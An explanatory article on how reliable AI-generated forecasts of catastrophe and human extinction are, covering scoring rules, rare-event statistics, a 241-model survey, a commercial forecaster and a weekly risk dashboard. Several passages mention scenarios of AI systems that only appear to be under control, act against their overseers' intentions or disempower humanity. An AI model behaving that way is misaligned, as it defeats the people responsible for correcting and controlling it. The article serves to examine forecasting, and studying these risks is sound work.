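# How reliable are AI-generated long-run forecasts of catastrophe and human extinction?

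## What a long-run catastrophe forecast claims, and why it is hard to score

A long-run catastrophe forecast gives the probability of a worldwide disaster by a date at least a decade away, such as a 5% chance that some event kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. These forecasts used to come from philosophers, surveys of scientists and forecasting tournaments, in which people state probabilities for future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are in. Researchers call the people with the best records in these tournaments superforecasters. Language models now produce catastrophe forecasts too, in minutes and for a few dollars. It is hard to judge whether to trust these forecasts because people have to decide long before the outcomes are known.

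### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a set research procedure, that states probabilities for future events. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the start-up FutureSearch was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system split the research among several subagents, cited 212 sources and returned 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Its rationale listed obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people may bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and the country does not routinely count colds. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The similar forecasts do not show that any of them is accurate, and their accuracy will not be known until 2040.

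*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, works. Several agents work independently on a yes-or-no question. Each searches for news, chooses its next search based on the results, and ends with written reasoning and a probability. A supervising agent then looks for conflicts in their reasoning and runs further searches to settle them, often for a base rate (how often events of that kind have happened in the past). It produces one reconciled probability, which a statistical formula then adjusts.

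The repetition matters because single runs are unstable. An agent may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate, and a language model's output is partly random. Alur and colleagues found the plain average of many runs hard to beat. When they had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, accuracy fell because the model gave outliers too much weight. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, measured the instability on a catastrophe question. On a scale where 0 means that the differences between models and settings are all noise and 1 means that repeated runs reproduce them perfectly, single answers scored 0.54 and averages of five runs scored 0.85. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) examines what combining forecasts from several models can add. Averaging removes only noise, so any bias the runs share remains in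 the mean.

One bias that AI models share is a tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report that models often give around 60% to events that should get 85%, which they tentatively attribute to training on human feedback. They correct for this with Platt scaling, which raises high probabilities and lowers low ones. This improves scores on everyday questions, but its large effect on very low probabilities is easy to miss. In its simplest form, the correction raises the odds to a fixed power. With an illustrative power of 1.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 65%, while a forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. The correction can therefore cut a catastrophe forecast tenfold while barely changing forecasts near 50%, and there is no set of past catastrophes large enough to test whether that cut improves accuracy.

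### Threshold, deadline and cause

A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a few years, which today means over 800 million deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a similar threshold. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it as at least 10% of the population dying within five years (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Extinction means the death of everyone, or nearly everyone. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained (Hadshar).

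An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent collapse or loss of human control. It need not involve mass death. If AI systems permanently ran the world against human objections, eight billion people could still be alive. Extinction would be both a global and an existential catastrophe, so its forecast probability should not exceed that of either one by the same deadline. Either of those two could be more probable than the other.

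Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. The shorthand p(doom) stands for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction while others include lesser outcomes. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that "existential risk" is also ambiguous, because if it covers the loss of much of humanity's potential, someone has to define that potential. Kauk's question to the models combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and set no deadline, so the answers are not comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

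The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026 that shows how much a forecast depends on the question's wording. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. When the threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, the median fell to between 1% and 5%, depending on whether AI progress up to 2030 was assumed to be slow or rapid. These lower figures are conditional forecasts, meaning that they give the probability of one event if another happens. Assuming rapid progress, the median was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Under the same assumption, the panel's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. People may also disagree about which catastrophes AI has caused. Some panellists could hardly imagine a catastrophe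 in which AI played no part, and an engineered pandemic planned with a chatbot's help could be classified either way.

Forecasts of "catastrophe" differ in how much harm they require and by what date. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, used Autocast, a tool from the forecasting site Metaculus, to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a group of AI-risk sceptics who put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, but gave 30% to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The sceptics' two estimates differ in both deadline and threshold, so comparing them cannot show which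 mattered more.

### Calibration and the two scores

No one can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that the factual answer is known. The simplest test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 200 events is well calibrated at 10% if 20 of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

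The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score was introduced in meteorology in 1950 (*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). It has lasted because it is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*.

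The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. Here, higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The 70% forecast of rain earns ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not. This score is proper too, but it penalizes confident errors severely. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives this as the reason Metaculus adopted the score.

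The same essay notes that, as a side effect, a forecaster whose belief spans a wide range does best by reporting the mean of that range. Someone who considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right should state about 0.5%, which comes almost entirely from the higher figure.

### Why rare events defeat scoring

The trouble shows as soon as the probabilities get small.

| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
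|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

A 1% forecast states a risk 100 times as high as a 0.01% forecast, but if the event does not happen, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001. On a leaderboard, luck on a single ordinary question can outweigh that difference. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts more widely, but mostly in the unlikely case that the event happens.

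It can take hundreds of questions to distinguish an accurate forecaster of rare events from one whose probabilities are ten times too high. Suppose the true rate of some kind of event is 0.1%, and two forecasters answer the same independent questions about such events, one always with 0.1% and the other always with 1%. Each time nothing happens, the 0.1% forecaster gains ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.00905 nats on the other. Each time the event happens, the 0.1% forecaster loses ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats. The average gain is 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 ≈ 0.0067 nats per question. The total gain is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better forecaster, so odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or about 445 questions at that average rate.

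The figure of 445 is only an average. In about 64% of sets of 445, no event happens, and the record then favours the right forecaster by about 56 to 1, though a forecaster who had said 0.01% would score better still. In about 7% of sets, two or more events happen, and the record favours the wrong forecaster.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* finds that far more questions are needed in a less favorable set-up. It compares two hypothetical forecasters, one who knows every true probability and one who is just as good except for never going below 1%. They answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only about one question in a hundred can then reveal the flaw, and luck on the others swamps it. For the better forecaster to come out ahead with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the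 logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. The figure of 445 is much smaller because both forecasters answer the same questions, all about rare events. Even that number, which is close to the best case, is out of reach for global catastrophes, because a yearly risk supplies only one question a year and 445 questions would take 445 years.

Extinction is a single event, and if it happened, nobody would be in a position to score the forecasts, even though the tournament's definition allows for 5,000 survivors. Forecasts can therefore be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, and then the lowest one always scores best. Sempere makes the same point about pandemics. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance each year, the average wait for one is 50 years, and until it comes, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. A century without a catastrophe would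 not refute a high forecast, since the forecast may have prompted precautions that prevented one. The estimates are also in doubt before any scoring. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and allowed that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

### From a yearly risk to a century

Long deadlines also make small yearly risks look large. If the chance of a catastrophe is *h* each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is

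1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

An annual risk of 0.1% comes to about 9.5% over a century. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, which the formula converts to about 0.12% a year.

But it assumes that *h* never changes, and forecasters do not believe that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put that risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. Held for a decade, these rates give cumulative risks of 3% and 14%. The 2026 panel's catastrophe forecasts also imply a changing rate. With slow AI progress, its medians (0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050,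 2% by 2100) imply roughly 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% a year after that. This is only a rough reading, because medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but a single constant rate would hide the higher risk between 2030 and 2050.

Using a single yearly rate also ignores uncertainty about the rate itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is either zero or 2%, with even odds. Putting the average, 1%, into the formula gives 63% over a century. The correct figure is 43%, which is the average of the century-long risks under the two rates, 0% and 87%.

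### What can stand in for the outcome

Four kinds of indirect evidence remain. Short-run records show how well an AI forecaster does on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Research concentrates on these questions because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says, scientists do not want to wait fifty years for a result. Past events let researchers test forecasts over longer periods, if the model can make them without already knowing how the events turned out. In simulations, such as the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can replay one world many times and count how often each outcome occurs. Consistency checks can reveal errors before any outcome is known. For example, a model has made a mistake if it gives extinction by 2100 a higher probability than the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

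## 241 language models asked for the risk of extinction from AI

In November 2026 Kauk, a psychology researcher at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, put one question about extinction to 241 language models, and most of them gave a number not far from 10%. AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 disagreed widely. There is no outcome to score the models' forecasts against, and their agreement is good evidence only if their answers are independent, which there are strong reasons to think they aren't.

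### The question and the models

Kauk asked the models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity, using the exact wording of a question in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the survey covered 2,778 AI researchers and included several versions of the extinction question. The version Kauk used received 1,321 answers, and respondents could enter any number.

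The models came from OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many developers. Kauk started with the 452 entries in its catalogue and removed duplicates, coding tools, role-play models, image generators and models that answered through live web search. The final 241 came from 33 developers, 17 of them in the United States and 13 in China. Each model received the prompt five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort. The 3,330 calls cost about $35 in total, and 96.7% returned a usable answer. Because none of the models could search the web, they answered from memory, and their answers may differ from what a system like Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster would return after hours of searching and cross-checking.

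Each reply had to contain a probability, a 90% interval around it, a short explanation and the most likely primary cause, chosen from a list of four. The question matched the one in the 2023 survey, but the surrounding text differed. Kauk added the list of causes to the prompt, with definitions and examples such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, automated warfare, stolen models and AI systems that only appear to be under control. Kauk did not test whether including these descriptions raised the estimates.

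### What the models answered

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median is twice the researchers' median, but the models' mean is lower. A minority of researchers gave very high numbers, which raised the researchers' mean but not their median. Roughly one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, and at least one in twenty answered 0%, but almost no model gave either answer.

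The comparison slightly understates how much the models' answers vary, because each model's figure is an average of five runs and each researcher answered once. Correcting roughly for this with Kauk's reliability figures (0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the mean of five) gives the models a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' 23.0. The same figures imply that a model's single answers typically vary by about 4 points around its own average, so a model could easily return 8% on one run and 12% on the next.

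More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the fitted estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% at $16, so a user could get a lower estimate by choosing a cheaper model. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the differences between regions were not jointly significant at the usual threshold. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with each other more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points among models released from 5 March 2026 onward, compared with 5.5 among those released earlier.

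More reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it widened the intervals. Compared with medium effort, maximum effort raised the upper bound by 2.7 percentage points, and switching reasoning off lowered it by 1.5. We can't tell whether the wider intervals reflect better judgement, because no observation could show that these intervals are too narrow or too wide. The models were giving a range for a probability, and even if the catastrophe happened, nobody would learn whether its probability had been 5% or 50%.

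Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88% of the models' answers, competitive pressure between AI developers or states in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. The question itself probably favours loss of control, because permanent disempowerment of the whole species is close to a definition of losing control over AI, whereas a terrorist with an engineered virus would be more likely to kill people than disempower them.

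Business Insider instead asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to describe how AI might cause extinction and to rank the scenarios by likelihood. According to Sofokleous10's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), all four replied that many experts consider human misuse the more immediate threat, while Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely catastrophe. These answers are consistent with Kauk's results, because the most immediate threat need not be the one most likely to cause extinction.

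### Published estimates or self-knowledge

Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written. He found words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters" in 18% of the explanations. This is a crude count, since a model can draw on a published number without mentioning it. Many such numbers have been published. For example, a wiki article hosted by Sizzltek lists well-known people's p(doom) values, including 10% for the podcaster Lex Fridman, 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and roughly 10–30% for Elon Musk. A model trained on many such lists, along with the survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, could answer about 10% without analysing the risk.

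Alignment training, which developers use to make a model's behaviour acceptable, may narrow the answers further, because developers have little reason to want a chatbot that tells customers the risk of extinction is close to 100% or zero. If the models' answers repeat the 2023 survey, they are also stated with more confidence than the researchers who ran it had. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes those researchers' warning that expert predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

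Kauk also considers the possibility that AI systems are beginning to understand what they are capable of. Earlier experiments showed that language models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe behavioural tendencies they acquired in training. In simple tasks, a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can predict it. If this self-knowledge grows with capability, recent models' estimates could be based partly on what these systems can do. The higher estimates from expensive models and the closer agreement among newer ones fit this explanation, though Kauk says they do not establish it.

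The release dates are evidence against this explanation. A model released in 2026 is generally much more capable than one that cost the same in 2024. If capability drove the estimates up, newer models should give higher estimates than older ones at the same price, but Kauk found no clear rise (the odds grew by an estimated 6% a year, with a margin of error running from an 8% fall to a 22% rise). Expensive models may differ in some other way. For example, they tend to be larger and may have memorized more of the literature on AI risk. A model's knowledge of itself would also answer only a small part of the question, because the risk depends on what future systems will be like and on how companies and governments handle them.

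Kauk suggests comparing models' estimates with their scores on capability tests, or training a model without any published estimates to see whether its answer changes. The first test would show little on its own, because a more capable model is also likely to recall more of what people have written. The second is better but expensive, because it requires training a capable model on text stripped of these estimates. If that model still answered 10%, it could not be copying a published number, but it might be repeating the arguments behind those numbers. The training text would have to leave out those arguments too before anyone could treat the model's estimate as independent.

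### How many separate opinions the answers contain

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. The correlated group is therefore only as good as a smaller independent group of size

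*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number, 3 forecasters | Effective number, 241 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
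| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If we assume that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, Kauk's 241 models count as about two independent opinions. The true correlation on this question is unknown, because measuring the errors requires knowing the outcome. Kauk's reliability of 0.54 measures consistency between runs, not correlation between the models' errors, and would be the same whether the models were right or wrong.

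The best available guide to these forecasts is how models err on questions that have resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Models having seen some of the answers in training does not explain the result, since the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that showed no sign of this.

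On other tasks, language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 text items with known right answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Kauk's sample has about seven models per developer, so many of its models are closely related. The closer agreement among newer models could also mean that they share more of the same mistakes.

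The formula also reduces the effective sample size of human surveys. If the researchers' errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, their 1,321 answers would count as between 3 and 10 independent opinions, compared with 1.3 for Kauk's models at a correlation of 0.77. All these figures are rough, since the formula assumes equal correlations throughout and the measured correlations come from ordinary questions. The models' correlation could well be higher for extinction, because there are no outcomes to train on and the models were trained on much the same debate. If the true risk were 1%, the models' average estimate would be about nine percentage points too high, and adding another thousand similar models would not lower it.

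### Wording, persona and order

Kauk lists the use of one prompt in one language among the study's limitations. People's answers to nearly the same question have been very different from the models'. Kestin and Soares asked people at a talk at Harvard in March 2026, with two changes to the question. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

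Most of the gap between 5% and 50% probably comes from who attended, since the talk was based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the changes to the question may also have contributed. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who believed the risk was 0.01% had to give the same answer as someone who believed it was 4%. The question also assumed that companies would be unimpeded, which made the answer a conditional forecast.

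Adding a deadline seems to have changed researchers' estimates less than it should have. According to Sizzltek's wiki article, researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without a deadline. One explanation is that respondents expect the danger to come within a century or not at all. Another is that many of them have one general estimate for AI doom and give it regardless of the deadline. A model trained on their answers could do the same, so it would be worth running Kauk's prompt with deadlines of 10, 100 and 1,000 years.

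*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave substantially different estimates when the order in which they gave likelihoods changed. The models were working on problems that require several probabilities, and the likelihoods state how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Rewording one scenario, in which the person described is a doctor, left both models' median final probability at 99%. That is weak evidence of stability, because an answer so close to the maximum has little room to move.

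People are also sensitive to order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore in which agreement changed by up to eight points depending on which question came first. But models and people do not necessarily react to the same changes. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), four open models answered questions about affordable housing near to and far from home. Swapping the order shifted the estimated effect of distance for all four, while the shift among human respondents was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment did not directly compare the two groups' sensitivity, and housing preferences are very different from extinction risk, but it suggests that a model can match people's average answers under one wording and differ from them under another.

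Instructions and personas could make a larger difference. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that cast the model as an expert forecaster, asked for arguments on both sides, or told it to start from a base rate and adjust. For human extinction, the base-rate instruction leaves the model to choose its own reference class, the set of past cases from which the rate is taken. A model that used humanity's own record, which contains no extinctions, would start near zero, while one that used species displaced by more capable competitors would start much higher. Researchers can compare prompts by their accuracy on ordinary questions, but users have no such scores to help them choose a prompt for extinction forecasts.

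A chatbot may not endorse the usual number when the conversation is framed differently. A columnist at the Cyprus Mail (2026) asked ChatGPT whether it had the potential to destroy humanity, after reading that experts put the chance at 10% within ten years. It replied that the 10% figure "is not a scientific measurement" and that its present version could not simply decide to do so. One conversation proves little, and the columnist did not ask for a probability. Still, this exchange alone would give a reader a very different impression of what AI systems "think" than Kauk's paper would.

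### Noah Predict, Autocast and the decimal places

In September 2026 the British newspaper The Independent asked a commercial system, Noah Predict, whether AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. The system gave a probability of 0.85%, or about 1 in 118. newmoney's *Ο Independent έθεσε στην AI το εφιαλτικό ερώτημα* (2026) reports that the system followed 41 lines of inquiry, ran 108 research checks and drew on about 52 million data points. The system described three dangers: malicious use, excessive dependence on automated services, and loss of human control.

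These counts measure effort, but the data don't bear on the question. Noah Predict's *From data to decision* outlines a five-step method. The system collects public data, sorts events into risk categories, measures their volume, direction and rate of change, converts the results into indicators and forecasts, and has a language model explain them. This method might well detect a developing trade dispute. Noah Predict's *Prediction engine* advertises an average "narrative lead" of 6.4 hours, which suggests the product is built to spot stories early. But human extinction has never happened, so none of the 52 million data points records one, and a surge of news about AI risk can come from a resignation or a new book as easily as from a change in the danger. The outline does not explain how the system gets from such signals to a probability of extinction.

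Some people in the industry put the risk higher than Noah Predict does. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, about twelve times Noah Predict's estimate. The same article quotes an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who says of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Her objection applies equally to both estimates.

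However, Noah Predict's 0.85% and Kauk's 10% may be consistent. Noah Predict's figure covers only extinction within ten years, while Kauk's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. If the risk stayed at 0.85% per decade, which is unlikely, the cumulative risk would reach about 6% by 2100 and 10% after roughly 123 years.

In a livestream with Metaculus's director of product, Hanania asked the site's Autocast tool yet another question, whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. With 8.3 billion people alive, that means about 6.6 billion deaths and more than 1.6 billion survivors, which is far beyond a global catastrophe and far short of extinction. The nearest human forecasts on Metaculus concern more extreme outcomes. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers the five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that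 matches people across most mental work. By late 2025 the site's forecasters gave extinction by that deadline a 2% chance. They also gave a 2% chance to AI cutting the population below 5,000 before 2100. Any event that did so would also kill 80% of humanity, so forecasters who believe that 2% should answer Hanania's question with at least 2%. Autocast's own answers should follow the same rule, and users can check whether they do without waiting for 2100.

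Decimal places are useful in these forecasts for reporting small probabilities, because a forecaster limited to whole percentages would have to report a risk of 0.4% as zero. They can also describe the models' average answer precisely. With 241 models and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, Kauk's mean of 10.2% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so another batch of similar models would probably average between 9.6% and 10.8%. The true margin is somewhat wider, since models from the same developer resemble one another. The standard error describes only the models' answers, and would be the same whether the actual risk was 0.1% or 40%.

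No realistic test could confirm the second digit of the 0.85% risk estimate. With the logarithmic score, it takes about 445 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that a rate is 0.1% rather than 1%, and about 25,000 to reach the same odds that it is 0.85% rather than 1%. Converting the estimate to "1 in 118" implies even more precision, because it turns two digits into three.

Decimals could still help to track change. If one system answered the same question repeatedly, a rise from 0.85% to 1.2% might reflect new evidence, provided that the rise was larger than the noise between runs and that the model and prompt had stayed the same. The AIRO dashboard asks AI models the same questions every week. Its figures differ from Kauk's partly because its questions set deadlines.

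## A weekly dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four leading language models, which answer its questions every week. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026. The models' median forecast the day before was a 6% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. Unlike Kauk's survey and Noah Predict's answer, which were one-off results, AIRO is meant to show how the risk changes over time.

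### How the dashboard produces a forecast

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel consists of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with at most one from each family. The ECI combines results from many tests into one measure of general ability. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic.

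A rule like this stops the institute from choosing models whose answers it likes. But the ECI doesn't measure forecasting skill. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems that forecasting start-ups build, so AIRO probably doesn't use the most accurate AI forecasters available. The rule also allowed two companies to supply the whole panel. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on ordinary questions. If the errors of the panel's four models are equally correlated, the panel is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

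Each model does its own research using what Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls an "agentic harness", software that lets a model choose and carry out a series of actions. The model chooses what to search for, reads the sources it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources it relied on most. The dashboard shows the four models' forecasts separately, along with their unweighted median, which is the midpoint between the two middle forecasts. This way of combining forecasts is much simpler than the method of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster.

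*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policymakers who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. AIRO's rationales partly meet this requirement, since readers can at least check which evidence a model cites. The step from the evidence to the number is harder to check, because a paragraph that justifies 6% would usually justify 3% just as well. The rationales also don't resolve the essay's main objection, which is that no validated model or method produces these probabilities.

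### Events, thresholds and deadlines

AIRO's most severe questions cover three events: a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 10% of the world's people, one of that size with AI as the proximate cause, and human disempowerment that AI makes possible. The deadlines run from six months ahead to 2100. "Proximate cause" is a fairly narrow test. If two states went to nuclear war over a race to build AI, most readers would probably call the weapons the proximate cause, and the deaths would then count only towards the question about catastrophes from any cause.

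The models also forecast smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The thresholds for these harms include illness and economic damage as well as deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, equivalent to $2.2 million per death.

Other studies use very different exchange rates between deaths and dollars. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the expert study of 24 AI risks, treated a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in losses. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes research on AI-enabled terrorism in which he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more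 than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI.

| | Deaths | Or damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AIRO, one of its thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Casper and co-authors | 50, or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

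Setting a lower dollar value per death makes it easier for economic damage alone to meet the threshold. If $100 billion in damage counts as much as a million deaths, a recession could qualify as a catastrophe without killing anyone. That helps to explain why the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave "inequality & unemployment" more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, even assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Under that assumption, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. AIRO's models put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.47%, but their threshold was about 830 million deaths.

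### The forecasts of 10 September 2026

The first two rows of this table come from the launch announcement, and the third is the difference between them.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% | Within 12 months | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as proximate cause | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Other causes only | 0.03% | 0.63% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

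In the models' forecasts, AI accounts for a quarter of the catastrophe risk over the first year and about 70% by 2050. The institute's human experts, who answered a similar question a few months earlier, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, a third of the models' figure.

The models' forecasts also differed from one another. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two must average 6%, the median of all four, and since neither exceeds 7.5%, both are at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore far below the other three, which were fairly close together. The mean would have been 5.25%. The median ignores how far Opus 5 is from the rest, which is sensible if its answer was a mistake but loses useful information if its forecast reflected something the others missed.

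The forecasts for different deadlines also imply a yearly risk for each period. For AI, it is 0.01% over the first twelve months, then averages about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. A rise makes sense if the forecasts are based on much more dangerous systems arriving later this decade.

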